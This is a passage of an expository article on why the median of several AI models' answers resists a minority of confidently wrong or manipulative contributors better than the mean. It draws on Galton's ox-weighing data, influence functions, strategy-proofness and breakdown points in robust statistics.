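# Why a median of model outputs resists a minority of confidently wrong contributors while a mean does not

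## Combining several models' answers into one

Asking several AI models the same question and merging their answers is a common way to get a more reliable answer than a single model gives. Different models make different mistakes, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. The models whose answers are merged form a *panel*, which may also consist of several runs of the same model. Each member of the panel is a *contributor* and supplies one answer. A fixed rule then combines the answers into a single result. For numbers, the two most common rules are the mean and the median, which give nearly the same result on most questions. They differ when a contributor is badly wrong. A single extreme answer can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the accurate answers as long as the wrong contributors make up less than half the panel.

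Such panels are in regular use in forecasting. Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast real events, runs tournaments for AI bots, and in analyzing the spring 2026 round it treated the ten best bots as a team. On yes/no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March, it took the median of the bots' probabilities. On numeric questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, it averaged the bots' whole probability distributions rather than their single best guesses. The best bot alone scored 4.51 points below a team of ten professional forecasters, while merged teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below, though the comparison was quite noisy. In the next round, the ten-bot team trailed the professionals by only 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).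 Size alone does not make a panel good, since a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 points.

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's output. A developer who distrusts any one judge can use a panel of several. The Panel of LLM Evaluators, which Verga and colleagues introduced in 2024, reports the arithmetic mean of the judges' scores. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) study what happens to that mean when a judge fails. They say such panels usually have three to thirteen judges, since every extra judge costs money to run.

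A panel can even consist of one model, because language models pick their words partly at random and the same prompt can produce a different probability each time. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether an announced company takeover will close, attract a higher bid or collapse. Twelve research agents gather material on each deal, and a fine-tuned language model uses it to produce several outputs, which are merged into one forecast. The practice is widespread. After its tournament in the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus listed merging several forecasts among the best practices from its survey of bot makers.

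### Mean and median

Suppose five models estimate how many thousand cars a company will deliver next quarter, and they answer 340, 350, 355, 365 and 390. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, so here it is 1,800 / 5 = 360. The *median* is the middle answer once the answers are sorted, which is 355.

With an even number of contributors, there is no single middle answer. If a sixth model returns 400, the two middle answers are 355 and 365, and the usual convention is to take their midpoint, 360. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, mention other options, including taking the lower of the two, choosing between them at random, and accepting every value in the gap. They also point out that the median, unlike the mean, requires only that the answers can be ordered from lowest to highest. It therefore works on exam grades or on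 verdicts such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", for which an average has no meaning.

### Ordinary error and confident error

The five estimates above all come from *honest* contributors, meaning contributors that report their real estimates, with ordinary error. Ordinary errors are moderate in size and fall on both sides of the truth. The mean is an excellent rule for handling them. Acharya and colleagues explain that when judges' errors centre on the truth and very large ones are rare, averaging N independent judges cuts the variance to 1/N of a single judge's.

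A *wrong contributor* is one whose answer may be anything. Suppose the fifth model returns 390,000 because it counts individual cars, while the form is in thousands. The median of the five answers is still 355, but the mean is now 78,282, or about 78 million cars in a quarter. The error is confident in the sense that nothing marks the number as doubtful, so the merging rule gives it the same standing as the other four.

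A confidently wrong answer is one far from the rest for a quantity, or one near 0 or 1 on the wrong side for a probability. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.01 was confidently wrong, while a forecast of 0.6 where 0.8 would have been better was an ordinary error. Distance from the other answers is a poorer guide for probabilities because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

Misread units are a well-documented cause of confidently wrong answers. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) gave language models the same quantities in different notations. One model, Mistral Small 4, had 301 unit-conversion answers that were still wrong after an audit that allowed for differences of format. Of those, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000. This is consistent with a model giving a count of small units when the answer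 should be in large ones, though the outputs alone cannot show how the errors arise, and the test covered only four kinds of conversion problem. Models also have trouble catching unit errors in their own reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted errors midway through models' written reasoning. Planted arithmetic errors often led a model to check its work or go back, while unit errors frequently went unremarked through to the final answer. Larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly coped, but GPT-4o mini accepted a planted value, used it in later steps and gave 9,600 seconds as its final answer.

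In other cases the model's answer is right, but the parser, the code that extracts the number from the model's text, fails to read it. When *Same Quantity, Different Answer* asked for results in scientific notation, strict scoring accepted 5 of Mistral Small 4's 1,000 responses, while a more tolerant reading found the correct value in 996. The surrounding program determines how a rejected answer is recorded. The judging software that Acharya and colleagues used recorded unreadable output as a score of zero on every attribute, so a formatting error counted in the panel as the lowest possible rating. Across their thirteen judges, this happened in 0.6% of cases in one test set and 3.4% in another. For the smallest judge, on multilingual prompts, the rate was 33%.

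A sycophantic judge errs at the other end of the scale, rating nearly everything close to the maximum. Its score is therefore close to the other judges' scores when a response is good, and far too high only when the response is bad. Acharya and colleagues also list judges that confuse one attribute with another, and outputs that fall outside the scoring scale.

The last case is deliberate manipulation, where the wrong contributor is an attacker. Dietrich and List treat the general problem as strategic voting, in which a participant who cares about the group's result may do better by misstating an opinion than by giving it truthfully. In the first example, the five estimates average 360. If the operator of the last model wants to raise the mean by 40, to 400, they can add five times 40 to the model's answer and submit 590 instead of 390. The same exaggeration does not change the median, because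 390 was already above it.

These causes have little in common except their effect. Acharya and colleagues treat malfunctioning and hostile judges alike as *Byzantine faults*, a term from distributed computing for components whose output may be anything. This is a pessimistic way to model a parser that returns zeros, but a limit that holds against the most damaging answer possible also holds against every accident, including those nobody has thought of.

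### Galton's two notes of 1907

Francis Galton, the English statistician, made this argument for the median in "One Vote, One Value", a letter to *Nature* of 28 February 1907 that Karl Pearson recounts in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. Galton considered a jury setting damages and a committee deciding how much money to grant. He argued that each member should have equal authority, but that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". A juror can move the average further by naming a more extreme figure. In his memoirs the following year, which the blog Overcoming Bias quotes in *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*, Galton complained that an average gives unwisdom more weight than wisdom.

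He also made a democratic argument for the median. It is the only sum that a majority would not vote down, because more than half the members would think any higher sum too much and any lower sum too little. This argument is separate from the one about cranks and would hold in a committee without any.

A week later, Galton (1907) published the data in *Vox Populi*. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth had paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton borrowed the cards, set aside thirteen as defective or illegible, and put the remaining 787 in order. The middle guess was 1,207 lb and the dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of under 1 per cent. Galton did not report the mean. A reader named Hooker estimated it from the published table and wrote to *Nature* that it was much closer to the true weight than the median was. Galton replied that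 the exact mean was 1,197 lb.

In Galton's published figures, the mean missed by one pound and the median by nine. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found copying errors in two of the three numbers behind this comparison. Correcting them makes the comparison slightly worse for the median.

| | As Galton published it | As Wallis corrected it |
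|---|---|---|
| Weight of the dressed ox | 1,198 lb | 1,197 lb |
| Median of 787 guesses | 1,207 lb | 1,208 lb |
| Mean of 787 guesses | 1,197 lb | 1,197 lb |

On the corrected figures, the mean was exactly right. The guesses spread further below the median than above it. In Galton's table, the 5th-percentile guess was 133 lb below the median, and the 95th-percentile guess was 86 lb above it. The low guesses pulled the mean below the median, which happened to bring it to the ox's actual weight. Wallis adds that discarding equal numbers of guesses from both ends would have made the estimate worse by moving it towards the median.

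The competition had hardly any cranks in it, so it would be odd to treat this as a refutation of Galton. He remarked that the sixpenny fee deterred practical joking. The prize gave everyone a reason to try, many of the entrants were butchers and farmers, and Galton removed the defective cards before he began. In his reply to Hooker, a letter of 28 March 1907, he declined to debate whether the median comes nearer the truth. He made the narrower point that removing any one value from a series shifts the median by half a place, whereas in a small series it may change the mean a great deal. Juries and panels of three to thirteen AI judges are both small series.

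If the single winner among the 787 people who guessed the ox's weight had written a million pounds instead of 1,197, the mean guess would have risen to about 2,466 lb, more than twice the ox's weight. The median would have moved up one place, to the next card in the order. Dietrich and List make the same observation about a few stray guesses of zero or a million pounds.

Galton defended the median as the rule for combining the crowd's guesses about the ox, and reported the mean when a reader raised it. Many readers know the story as a success for averaging because James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) opens with it and gives the mean as the crowd's answer. David Levy and Sandra Peart at first denied that Galton had ever calculated a mean, then found it in his letter and apologised, in an exchange that Overcoming Bias reproduces. They held to their larger point that he favoured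 the median, which his letters support.

Galton defended the median because it limits how much any one contributor can change the result. That limit is worth having even if the mean is closer to the truth in a particular case. When every contributor is honest, the median is often less accurate than the mean, so whether the trade is a good one depends on how strong the protection is. This can be measured exactly for both methods. Suppose k of n contributors are wrong and can return any numbers, while the n − k honest answers stay fixed. The *worst-case shift* is the furthest the wrong contributors can move the result, and the *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of wrong contributors at which that shift has no limit.

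## Why distance moves the mean but not the median

Nine models estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their estimates are 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 108. These add up to 900, so the mean is 100. The median is the fifth estimate, which is also 100.

Suppose the model that answered 108 misplaces the decimal point and returns 1,080. The mean rises to 208, which is higher than any of the other eight answers, while the median stays at 100. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, lists wrong decimal points among the typical "gross errors" and puts the usual share of wrong values in a data set at 5 to 10 per cent. If each of the nine answers independently had that chance of being wrong, the panel would contain at least one gross error between 37 and 61 per cent of the time.

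| Ninth model's answer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,080 | 208 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | about 111,199 | 100 |
| 0 | 88 | 99 |

The other eight answers add up to 792, so if the ninth model answers x, the mean is

(792 + x) / 9 = 88 + x/9.

Adding nine units to x, the ninth model's answer, raises the mean by one unit, however large x already is. The median always stays between the two middle answers of the other eight models, which are 99 and 100. It is 99 if x is below 99, 100 if x is above 100, and x itself if x falls between them.

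### Squared and absolute distance

The mean and the median each lie as close as possible to all the answers, but they measure closeness differently.

The mean is the value c that makes the sum of squared distances, Σ(xᵢ − c)², as small as possible. To check this, write x̄ for the mean and split each distance into two parts, xᵢ − c = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − c). Squaring and adding over all n answers gives

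Σ(xᵢ − c)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − c)².

The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Only n(x̄ − c)² depends on c, and it is smallest when c = x̄.

The mean c therefore satisfies Σ(xᵢ − c) = 0, so the distances to the answers above c add up to the same total as the distances to the answers below. Each contributor pulls the mean towards its own answer in proportion to its distance, so one contributor that is far enough away can outweigh any number of others. When the ninth model answers 1,080, the mean is 208. The other eight answers all lie below the mean, at distances that add up to 872, and the wrong answer lies 872 above it.

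The median is the value of c that minimises the sum of absolute distances to the answers, Σ|xᵢ − c|. Suppose c lies between two answers, with L answers below it and R above. If c moves up by a step d too small to pass any answer, its distance to each lower answer grows by d and its distance to each upper answer shrinks by d, so the total changes by d(L − R). Moving up therefore reduces the total when more answers lie above c than below, and moving down reduces it when more lie below. The total is smallest at the middle answer, where moving in either direction doesn't reduce it.

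On the original panel, the total distance is 34 at c = 100 and 35 at both 99 and 101. Changing 108 to 1,080 adds 972 to all three totals, so 100 still gives the smallest total. Every contributor has equal weight, and only which side of the result its answer lies on matters.

*M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, proves the same result for any distribution of answers. The average absolute distance from c to the answers changes with c at the rate 2F(c) − 1, where F(c) is the share of answers at or below c, so the rate is zero when half the answers lie on each side. With an even number of answers, the rate is zero throughout the gap between the middle two. For the eight honest answers alone, every value from 99 to 100 gives the same total distance of 26. The ninth answer can therefore determine where in that gap the median falls, but it can't move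 the median outside the gap, because there the other eight outweigh it.

A rule can take distance into account and still resist an extreme answer. The notes also describe a compromise due to the statistician Peter Huber, in which the penalty grows with the square of distance up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. An answer's pull on the result therefore grows until the threshold and then stays constant, whereas the mean is vulnerable because an answer's pull on it grows without limit. With a threshold of 10, Huber's rule gives 100 on the original nine answers, the same as the mean, because they all lie within 10 of it. If the ninth answer is changed to 1,080 or even a million, the result is 100.25.

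### The influence function

Hampel's *influence function* measures the effect of one extra answer without reference to a particular panel. If we mix a small share t of answers equal to x into a very large population of answers, the influence of x is the resulting shift in the mean or median, divided by t, in the limit as t approaches zero.

If the original mean is μ, the new mean is (1 − t)μ + tx. The shift is t(x − μ), so the influence on the mean is

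x − μ,

which grows without limit as x moves away. Galton's complaint that an average gives cranks power in proportion to their crankiness is therefore literally true.

For the median m, suppose that x lies above it. The added answers dilute the share of answers below any point c short of x to (1 − t)F(c). The new median is the point where this share equals one half, so F(c) = 1/(2(1 − t)), which is close to 1/2 + t/2 when t is small. The median thus has to move up past an extra share t/2 of the original answers. If f(m) is the density of answers at the median, meaning the share of answers per unit of distance there, passing them takes a move of about t/(2f(m)). An x below the median causes the same shift downwards, so the influence on the median is

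sign(x − m) / (2f(m)),

where the sign is +1 above the median and −1 below it. The size of x − m does not appear. The derivation does not need symmetrical answers either, and *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) uses an equivalent formula for a family of lopsided distributions. For normally distributed answers with standard deviation σ, the density at the median is 1/(σ√(2π)), and the influence is σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ, in either direction.

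These formulas describe the effect of an infinitesimal share of answers, but they also approximate what happens in a small panel well. According to the lecture notes *Estimates Viewed as Functionals*, adding one answer to n others shifts the result by roughly its influence divided by n + 1. Hampel's survey includes a real example, a 1905 comparison of two sleeping drugs in ten patients. The difference in extra sleep was between 0 and 2.4 hours in nine of the patients and 4.6 hours in the tenth. Without the 4.6, the mean is 1.24. The formula predicts that adding it shifts the mean by (4.6 − 1.24)/10, or 0.34, which gives the actual mean of 1.58. The median is 1.3 with or without the 4.6. Textbooks had long used these figures as an example of normally distributed data. Hampel found that ten alternatives to the mean, including the median, all fell between 1.24 and 1.40.

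Statisticians call the largest possible influence, in absolute value, the *gross-error sensitivity*, and it is infinite for the mean. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) gives a version for a finite panel of n answers, which is n + 1 times the largest shift that adding one answer can cause. If a tenth model joins the original nine and answers 1,080, the mean rises from 100 to 198, and a larger answer would raise it further. The median rises to 100.5, the midpoint of 100 and 101, and no tenth answer can move it more than half a unit. The median's sensitivity on this panel is therefore 10 × 0.5 = 5. The formula for normally distributed answers with the same spread gives about 6.

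The effect of one wrong contributor on the median also shrinks quickly as the panel grows. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, compare it with the median's ordinary error when the honest answers are independent and normal. The ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the shift from changing one answer shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Quadrupling the panel therefore halves the ordinary error but cuts the wrong contributor's effect to about a quarter. They also prove that, on large panels, no rule with ordinary error of order 1/√n can reduce the effect of a changed answer below order 1/n. The median is thus close to the best possible in this respect, though a panel of nine is small for a result of this kind.

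A single answer can move the median only so far, but that limit can be large. The limit depends on f(m), so the median is steady only when many answers lie close to it. The MIT notes give the example of a distribution with half its answers between 0 and 1 and the other half between 2 and 3. Because no answers lie near the middle, one extra answer can move the median across the gap. In such a case, the sample median may not converge, however many answers the sample contains.

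Answers near the centre also have more influence on the median than on the mean. An answer just above the centre barely affects the mean, but its influence on the median is already the full 1.25σ. About 79 per cent of normally distributed answers lie within 1.25σ of the centre, so most honest contributors have more influence on the median than on the mean. In the nine-model panel, moving the ninth answer from 99 to 100 moves the median by one unit and the mean by a ninth of a unit.

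### Exaggeration and Moulin's theorem

An operator can steer the nine-model panel's mean by exaggerating, as in the car-delivery example. Suppose the operator of the model that answered 108 believes that figure and wants the panel to adopt it. The other eight answers sum to 792, so submitting 9 × 108 − 792 = 180 makes the mean exactly 108. Another operator who wants the result to be 92 can exaggerate in the other direction. No mean satisfies both, so they can keep submitting more extreme answers until they reach the ends of the scale, if it has any.

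Under the median, the operator who believes 108 has nothing to gain by exaggerating. The result is 100, and any submission above 100 leaves it there. A submission below 100 can only lower the result, moving it further from 108. The same holds in reverse for the operator whose model answered 92, and the operator whose model answered 100 already has the result they prefer. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) goes through the same three cases in a general proof. The proof depends on a property economists call *uncompromising*, which means that moving an answer further out on the side of the result where it already lies doesn't change the result.

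This argument assumes that contributors have *single-peaked* preferences. Each contributor has one favourite result and prefers the nearer of any two results on the same side of that favourite. Preferences need not be symmetrical, so an operator who wants 108 may dislike 110 more than 100. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no contributor with single-peaked preferences can get a result it prefers by misreporting its favourite, whatever the others submit.

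The economist Duncan Black argued in 1948 that the median is strategy-proof for an odd number of voters. In 1980 Hervé Moulin identified all the strategy-proof rules for choosing a point on a line when contributors may have any single-peaked preferences. He required that the rule treat all contributors alike and never choose a result when another would suit everyone better. He also assumed that the rule uses only each contributor's favourite result, but Weymark shows that this follows from the other conditions. The strategy-proof rules are then exactly those that add n − 1 fixed numbers to the n answers and take the median of all 2n − 1. Under these rules, no group can coordinate its answers so that every member does better.

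Economists call the fixed numbers *phantom voters*. A panel of nine has eight of them. If four are at minus infinity and four at plus infinity, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. A phantom can also serve as a default value. With two models and one phantom at 100, the result differs from 100 only if both models answer above it or both answer below it. No placement of phantoms produces the mean. The mean meets Moulin's other conditions, so it cannot be strategy-proof.

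An operator can also gain by misreporting to a panel with an even number of models, because the usual median averages the two middle answers. Without the ninth answer, the eight honest answers have a median of 99.5, halfway between 99 and 100. If the operator of the model that answered 100 submits 101 instead, the median becomes exactly 100, which is the result they wanted. The gain is small, since raising the answer above 101 has no further effect. Always taking the lower of the two middle answers, or using an odd number of models, removes this gain.

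The theorem's conclusion that no other rules are strategy-proof depends on allowing lopsided preferences. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that additional rules are strategy-proof if contributors care only about the distance from their favourite, not the direction. The median is still strategy-proof under that condition.

An attacker may not have single-peaked preferences. Someone who wants the panel to be wrong in either direction likes very high and very low results equally. Moulin's theorem does not imply that such a person benefits from being truthful, but with eight honest answers, they still cannot move the median outside the range from 99 to 100.

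Strategy-proofness doesn't protect against mistakes. With all eight phantoms at plus infinity, the rule returns the largest of the nine answers. No operator with single-peaked preferences can gain by lying under this rule, but a misplaced decimal point in one answer makes the result 1,080.

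## The breakdown point

One wrong contributor can barely move the median of the nine-model panel, but five can move it anywhere, because the middle answer can then be one of theirs. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of wrong answers that can move an estimate without limit. On this panel, it is 5/9 for the median and 1/9 for the mean.

### Origins

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis, alongside the influence function. The influence function approximates the effect of wrong answers as proportional to their share, which is accurate only when the share is small. Hampel wanted a rough guide to how large the share could get before the approximation failed. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), he recalls that the simplest guide he could think of was the distance to the nearest "pole", the share of wrong answers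 at which the result can go to infinity. He published a slightly different version of the breakdown point in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971).

Hampel credits the statistician J. L. Hodges with inspiring the breakdown point. In 1967 Hodges proposed a measure called tolerance. *Breakdown-point for Spatially and Temporally Correlated Observations* (2003) describes it as involving the replacement of some observations with extreme values to see how the estimate changes. Hampel adds that Hodges's concept was much more limited than the breakdown point, and that Hodges's paper never uses the term "breakdown point", despite a later claim that it does.

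Hampel's definition applies to whole distributions, in effect to an unlimited supply of answers. David Donoho in 1982, and Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983, gave a simpler version for a finite set of numbers. Hampel never saw the need for a general finite version, because he thought different problems called for different ones. But Donoho and Huber's version applies directly to a panel of nine models.

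### The definition, and its value for the mean and median

Take n honest answers x₁, …, xₙ and a merging rule T. Let b(m) be the worst-case shift, the furthest the result can move from T(x₁, …, xₙ) when someone replaces up to m of the answers with any numbers at all. The breakdown point is

ε* = (1/n) × the smallest m for which b(m) is infinite.

An infinite b(m) means that for every bound, some choice of m replacements takes the result past it. The definition concerns the most damaging replacements for one set of answers and involves no probabilities.

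Adding nB to one of n answers moves their mean by B, and B can be any amount. So b(1) is infinite and the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which tends to zero as the panel grows. Each answer has less weight in a larger panel, but a proportionally larger error moves the mean just as far.

The median's breakdown point is ⌈n/2⌉/n, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, write the equivalent ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Proving this requires showing that fewer than half the answers cannot break the median and that half, rounded up, can.

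Suppose first that m is less than n/2. Let L and H be the lowest and highest of the remaining honest answers. The honest answers are a majority, so more than half of all the answers are at or below H. If n is odd, the middle answer is therefore at or below H. If n is even, at least n/2 + 1 answers are honest, so both middle answers are at or below H, and so is their midpoint. By the same argument from the other end, the median is at or above L. These bounds hold whatever the wrong answers are. L and H lie within the range of the original n answers, so the median does too, and b(m) is finite.

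Let m be n/2, rounded up if n is odd, and let all m wrong contributors submit the same number N, far above every honest answer. If n is odd, they are a majority and the median is N. If n is even, the two middle answers are N and H, the highest honest answer, so the median is (H + N)/2. In both cases the median grows without limit as N does. Always taking the lower of the two middle answers doesn't help, because the wrong contributors can instead submit a number far below every honest answer.

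If the four lowest answers on the nine-model panel, 92 to 99, all become a million, the median is 108, the highest honest answer. If a fifth answer also becomes a million, the median does too.

The breakdown point of the mean and the median depends only on n, but for other statistics it can also depend on the data. One example is the median absolute deviation, which measures spread as the median of the answers' distances from their median. Davies and Gather give eleven numbers between 1.0 and 1.9, five of which are 1.3. Changing the 1.0 to 1.3 makes six of the eleven identical, so the median absolute deviation falls to zero, which statisticians count as breakdown for a measure of spread. The breakdown point is therefore 1/11, but it would be 5/11 if all eleven numbers were different. This matters to anyone who uses the median absolute deviation to decide which answers are outliers, since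 models asked for an estimate may well return the same round number.

### Different conventions

Some authors define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of wrong answers a rule can tolerate, instead of the smallest fraction that breaks it. Examples are another chapter of the MIT lecture notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), and Loh's slides, *Robust statistics* (2023). Under this convention, the mean's breakdown point is 0 and the median's is ⌊(n−1)/2⌋/n. The values under the two conventions always differ by 1/n, which is negligible for a thousand answers but large for the panels of three to thirteen judges that Acharya and colleagues describe.

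| Panel size | Wrong answers the median tolerates | As a fraction | Wrong answers that break it | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 3 | 3/5 |
| 9 | 4 | 4/9 | 5 | 5/9 |
| 10 | 4 | 2/5 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 13 | 6 | 6/13 | 7 | 7/13 |

A median of three judges can tolerate only one wrong judge, although its breakdown point of 2/3 may suggest that it can tolerate nearly two thirds of them being wrong. The number of wrong answers tolerated is harder to misread than a fraction. It also shows that adding a fourth judge to three, or a tenth to nine, does not increase the tolerance.

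Wrong answers can replace honest ones or be added to them. In a fixed panel, a model that malfunctions replaces an honest answer with a wrong one. In an open tournament, an attacker may enter extra bots without changing the honest ones. If m wrong answers join n honest ones, the wrong fraction is m/(n + m), and the *addition breakdown point* is the smallest such fraction that can push the result beyond any bound. It is 1/(n + 1) for the mean. For the median it is exactly 1/2 for every n, because the honest answers remain a majority until m reaches n. Breaking the nine-model panel's median takes five replacements or nine additions, and in both cases wrong answers make up at least half of the final panel.

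*Finite sample breakdown point of multivariate regression depth median* (Zuo, 2020) traces both versions to Donoho and Huber's 1983 paper. Researchers have often used whichever version made their derivation easier. *Some quantitative relationships between two types of finite sample breakdown point* (Zuo, 2001) shows how to convert one into the other.

### Why one half is the limit

Suppose four models answer 100, 101, 1,100 and 1,101. Two are wrong, but the numbers do not show which two. The original answers may have been 100, 101, 100 and 101, with the last two replaced, or 1,100, 1,101, 1,100 and 1,101, with the first two replaced. A merging rule receives the same four numbers in both cases, so it must return the same result.

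If the rule shifts along with its data, so that adding 1,000 to every answer adds 1,000 to the result, then its results for the two possible honest panels are exactly 1,000 apart. Its result for the mixed panel must therefore be at least 500 away from one of them. The same argument works for any gap, so a gap of a billion would force an error of at least half a billion.

The general proof follows the same idea, and Oja (2005), in another comment under the same title as Hampel's, gives its shortest form. Statisticians call a rule *translation equivariant* if

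T(x₁ + c, …, xₙ + c) = T(x₁, …, xₙ) + c

for every set of answers and every c. Split the n answers into a group A of m answers, where m is at least n/2, and a group B with the rest. Make one altered panel by adding c to every answer in A, and another by subtracting c from every answer in B. Each differs from the original in at most m answers. Every answer in the panel with A raised is also exactly c higher than its counterpart in the panel with B lowered, so the two results differ by c. At least one of them is therefore c/2 or more away from the original result. Since c can be as large as we like, b(m) is infinite.

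Every translation-equivariant rule therefore breaks by the time ⌈n/2⌉ answers are wrong. In an odd panel, that is slightly more than half the answers, but the fraction of wrong answers a rule can tolerate is always below one half. Rousseeuw (2005), another commentator, credits the result to Donoho's 1982 work.

The median is not the only rule that reaches the limit. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) shows that symmetric rules have a breakdown point of one half if an answer's pull never decreases with distance but stays below some ceiling. Huber's own compromise between the mean and the median is one of these rules. Other positions in the sorted list do worse than the middle. The MIT chapter proves that the j-th lowest of n answers tolerates j − 1 or n − j wrong ones, whichever is fewer, so the third lowest of nine tolerates two and the highest tolerates none.

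### Rules that never break

The proof fails for a rule that does not shift with its data. A rule that always returns 7 never breaks down, because replacing any number of answers leaves its result unchanged. Oja calls such constant rules "stupid", but under the definition their breakdown point is 1, the highest possible value.

The MIT chapter mentions a less obvious example, the rule that returns the smallest absolute value among the answers. It tolerates n − 1 wrong answers out of n, because the result always lies between zero and the absolute value of the one remaining honest answer. Yet a single contributor can force the result to zero by submitting zero. Xuming He (2005) points out that any estimate can be made unbreakable by cutting it off at −n and n. In the nine-model panel, where the true value is 100, cutting off the mean this way gives a rule that can't break down but returns 9.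 He considers such constructions mathematically legitimate but contrary to the purpose of the concept, and advises readers to follow the spirit of any definition of the breakdown point rather than its letter.

A cut-off can also be sensible. In *Breakdown and Groups*, the paper to which all these comments respond, Davies and Gather (2005) note that knowing the range of possible values in advance is enough to give a breakdown point of 1. If the operators of the nine-model panel know that the quantity lies between 0 and 1,000 and limit each answer to that range, the mean never breaks down in the formal sense, but one wrong answer of 1,000 still raises it to about 199.

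Several commentators tried to repair the definition to exclude the constant rule. Genton and Lucas (2005) propose that an estimate breaks down when it no longer carries information about the uncontaminated data. A constant never carries any, so it breaks down immediately. Tyler (2005) suggests that a rule breaks down when its result can reach the edge of the set of values it can return, which also makes a constant break down immediately.

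Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, reject Genton and Lucas's proposal and argue that breakdown should refer to how far a result is from where it ought to be. As an example, they imagine a law requiring German insurers to assume a male life expectancy of 75, whatever the data. The insurers would notice the effect but would not be ruined. A required value of 65 would ruin them, because it is much further from actual life expectancy. Davies and Gather also show that the proposed definition is easy to defeat. If an estimate has broken down under that definition, adding a tiny wave-like term makes the result depend slightly on the clean data again, and the breakdown point returns to 1.

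### What the number leaves out

The breakdown point marks where the damage becomes unlimited, but not how large it can be before then. The median of nine answers has the same breakdown point whether the honest answers run from 92 to 108 or from zero to a million, though four wrong contributors can move the median much further in the second case. In the slides, Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" because it does not depend on how the answers are distributed.

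Davies and Gather's rejoinder gives an example in which the median changes abruptly. They start with twenty numbers drawn from a normal distribution around zero and move them, one at a time, about 200 units to the right. After nine moves the median is still about zero. The tenth move takes it to about 100, midway between the two groups. They think "breakdown" is a fair word for this.

Hampel always intended the breakdown point to be used with the influence function and the *bias function*, which gives the worst-case shift for every share of wrong answers. As a rule of thumb, he says, predictions from the influence function are very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median of a large panel, the predictions are therefore very accurate with up to about one wrong contributor in eight and still usable with somewhat more than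 one in four.

A high breakdown point also does not guarantee a good rule. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, writes that his 1983 paper with Donoho helped give some people an exaggerated idea of the importance of high-breakdown methods in regression. He thinks insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50 per cent is just as foolish as uncritically using a method with one below 5 per cent. The mean's breakdown point is below 5 per cent when a panel has more than twenty members. Xuming He agrees that there is usually no good reason to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, and recommends weighing it against other qualities.

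An example in Tyler's comment shows that the breakdown point can mislead, because the setting with the higher breakdown point is not necessarily better for the data at hand. The example uses *redescending* rules, under which an answer's pull on the result first grows with its distance from the result, then shrinks back towards zero. Such a rule in effect looks for where the answers are most densely packed, using a window whose width the user chooses. Tyler simulated data with 80 per cent of the points spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 20 per cent in a tight cluster around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a narrow window, the result lies in the tight cluster and would move with it to infinity, so 20 per cent of the data can make the rule break down. With a very wide window, the result is practically the mean of all the data, yet the rule would not break down even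 if 45 per cent of the data went to infinity, because those points would eventually fall outside the window.

Tyler also shows that a redescending rule can survive a wrong majority if the wrong answers are more spread out than the honest ones. The limit of one half comes from the worst case, where the wrong answers have the same spread as the honest ones but center on a different value. An attacker who controls half the panel can easily arrange this, but models that fail independently and in different ways are unlikely to produce it.

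### Davies and Gather's objection

Davies and Gather argue that the breakdown point succeeded because of the symmetries of the problems in which statisticians first used it. The proof of the one-half limit relies on shifting all the data, which moves the result by a known amount that can be as large as we like. They prove a general version in which other transformations replace the shift, such as stretching the data when measuring their spread. For problems with no such transformation, the proof gives no limit. They knew of no such problem in which anyone had shown that all reasonable rules must have a breakdown point below 1.

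They also think the concept is fragile even for rules that do shift with their data. They compare two sets of six numbers, where λ is a very large number:

- 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ
- 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.51 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ

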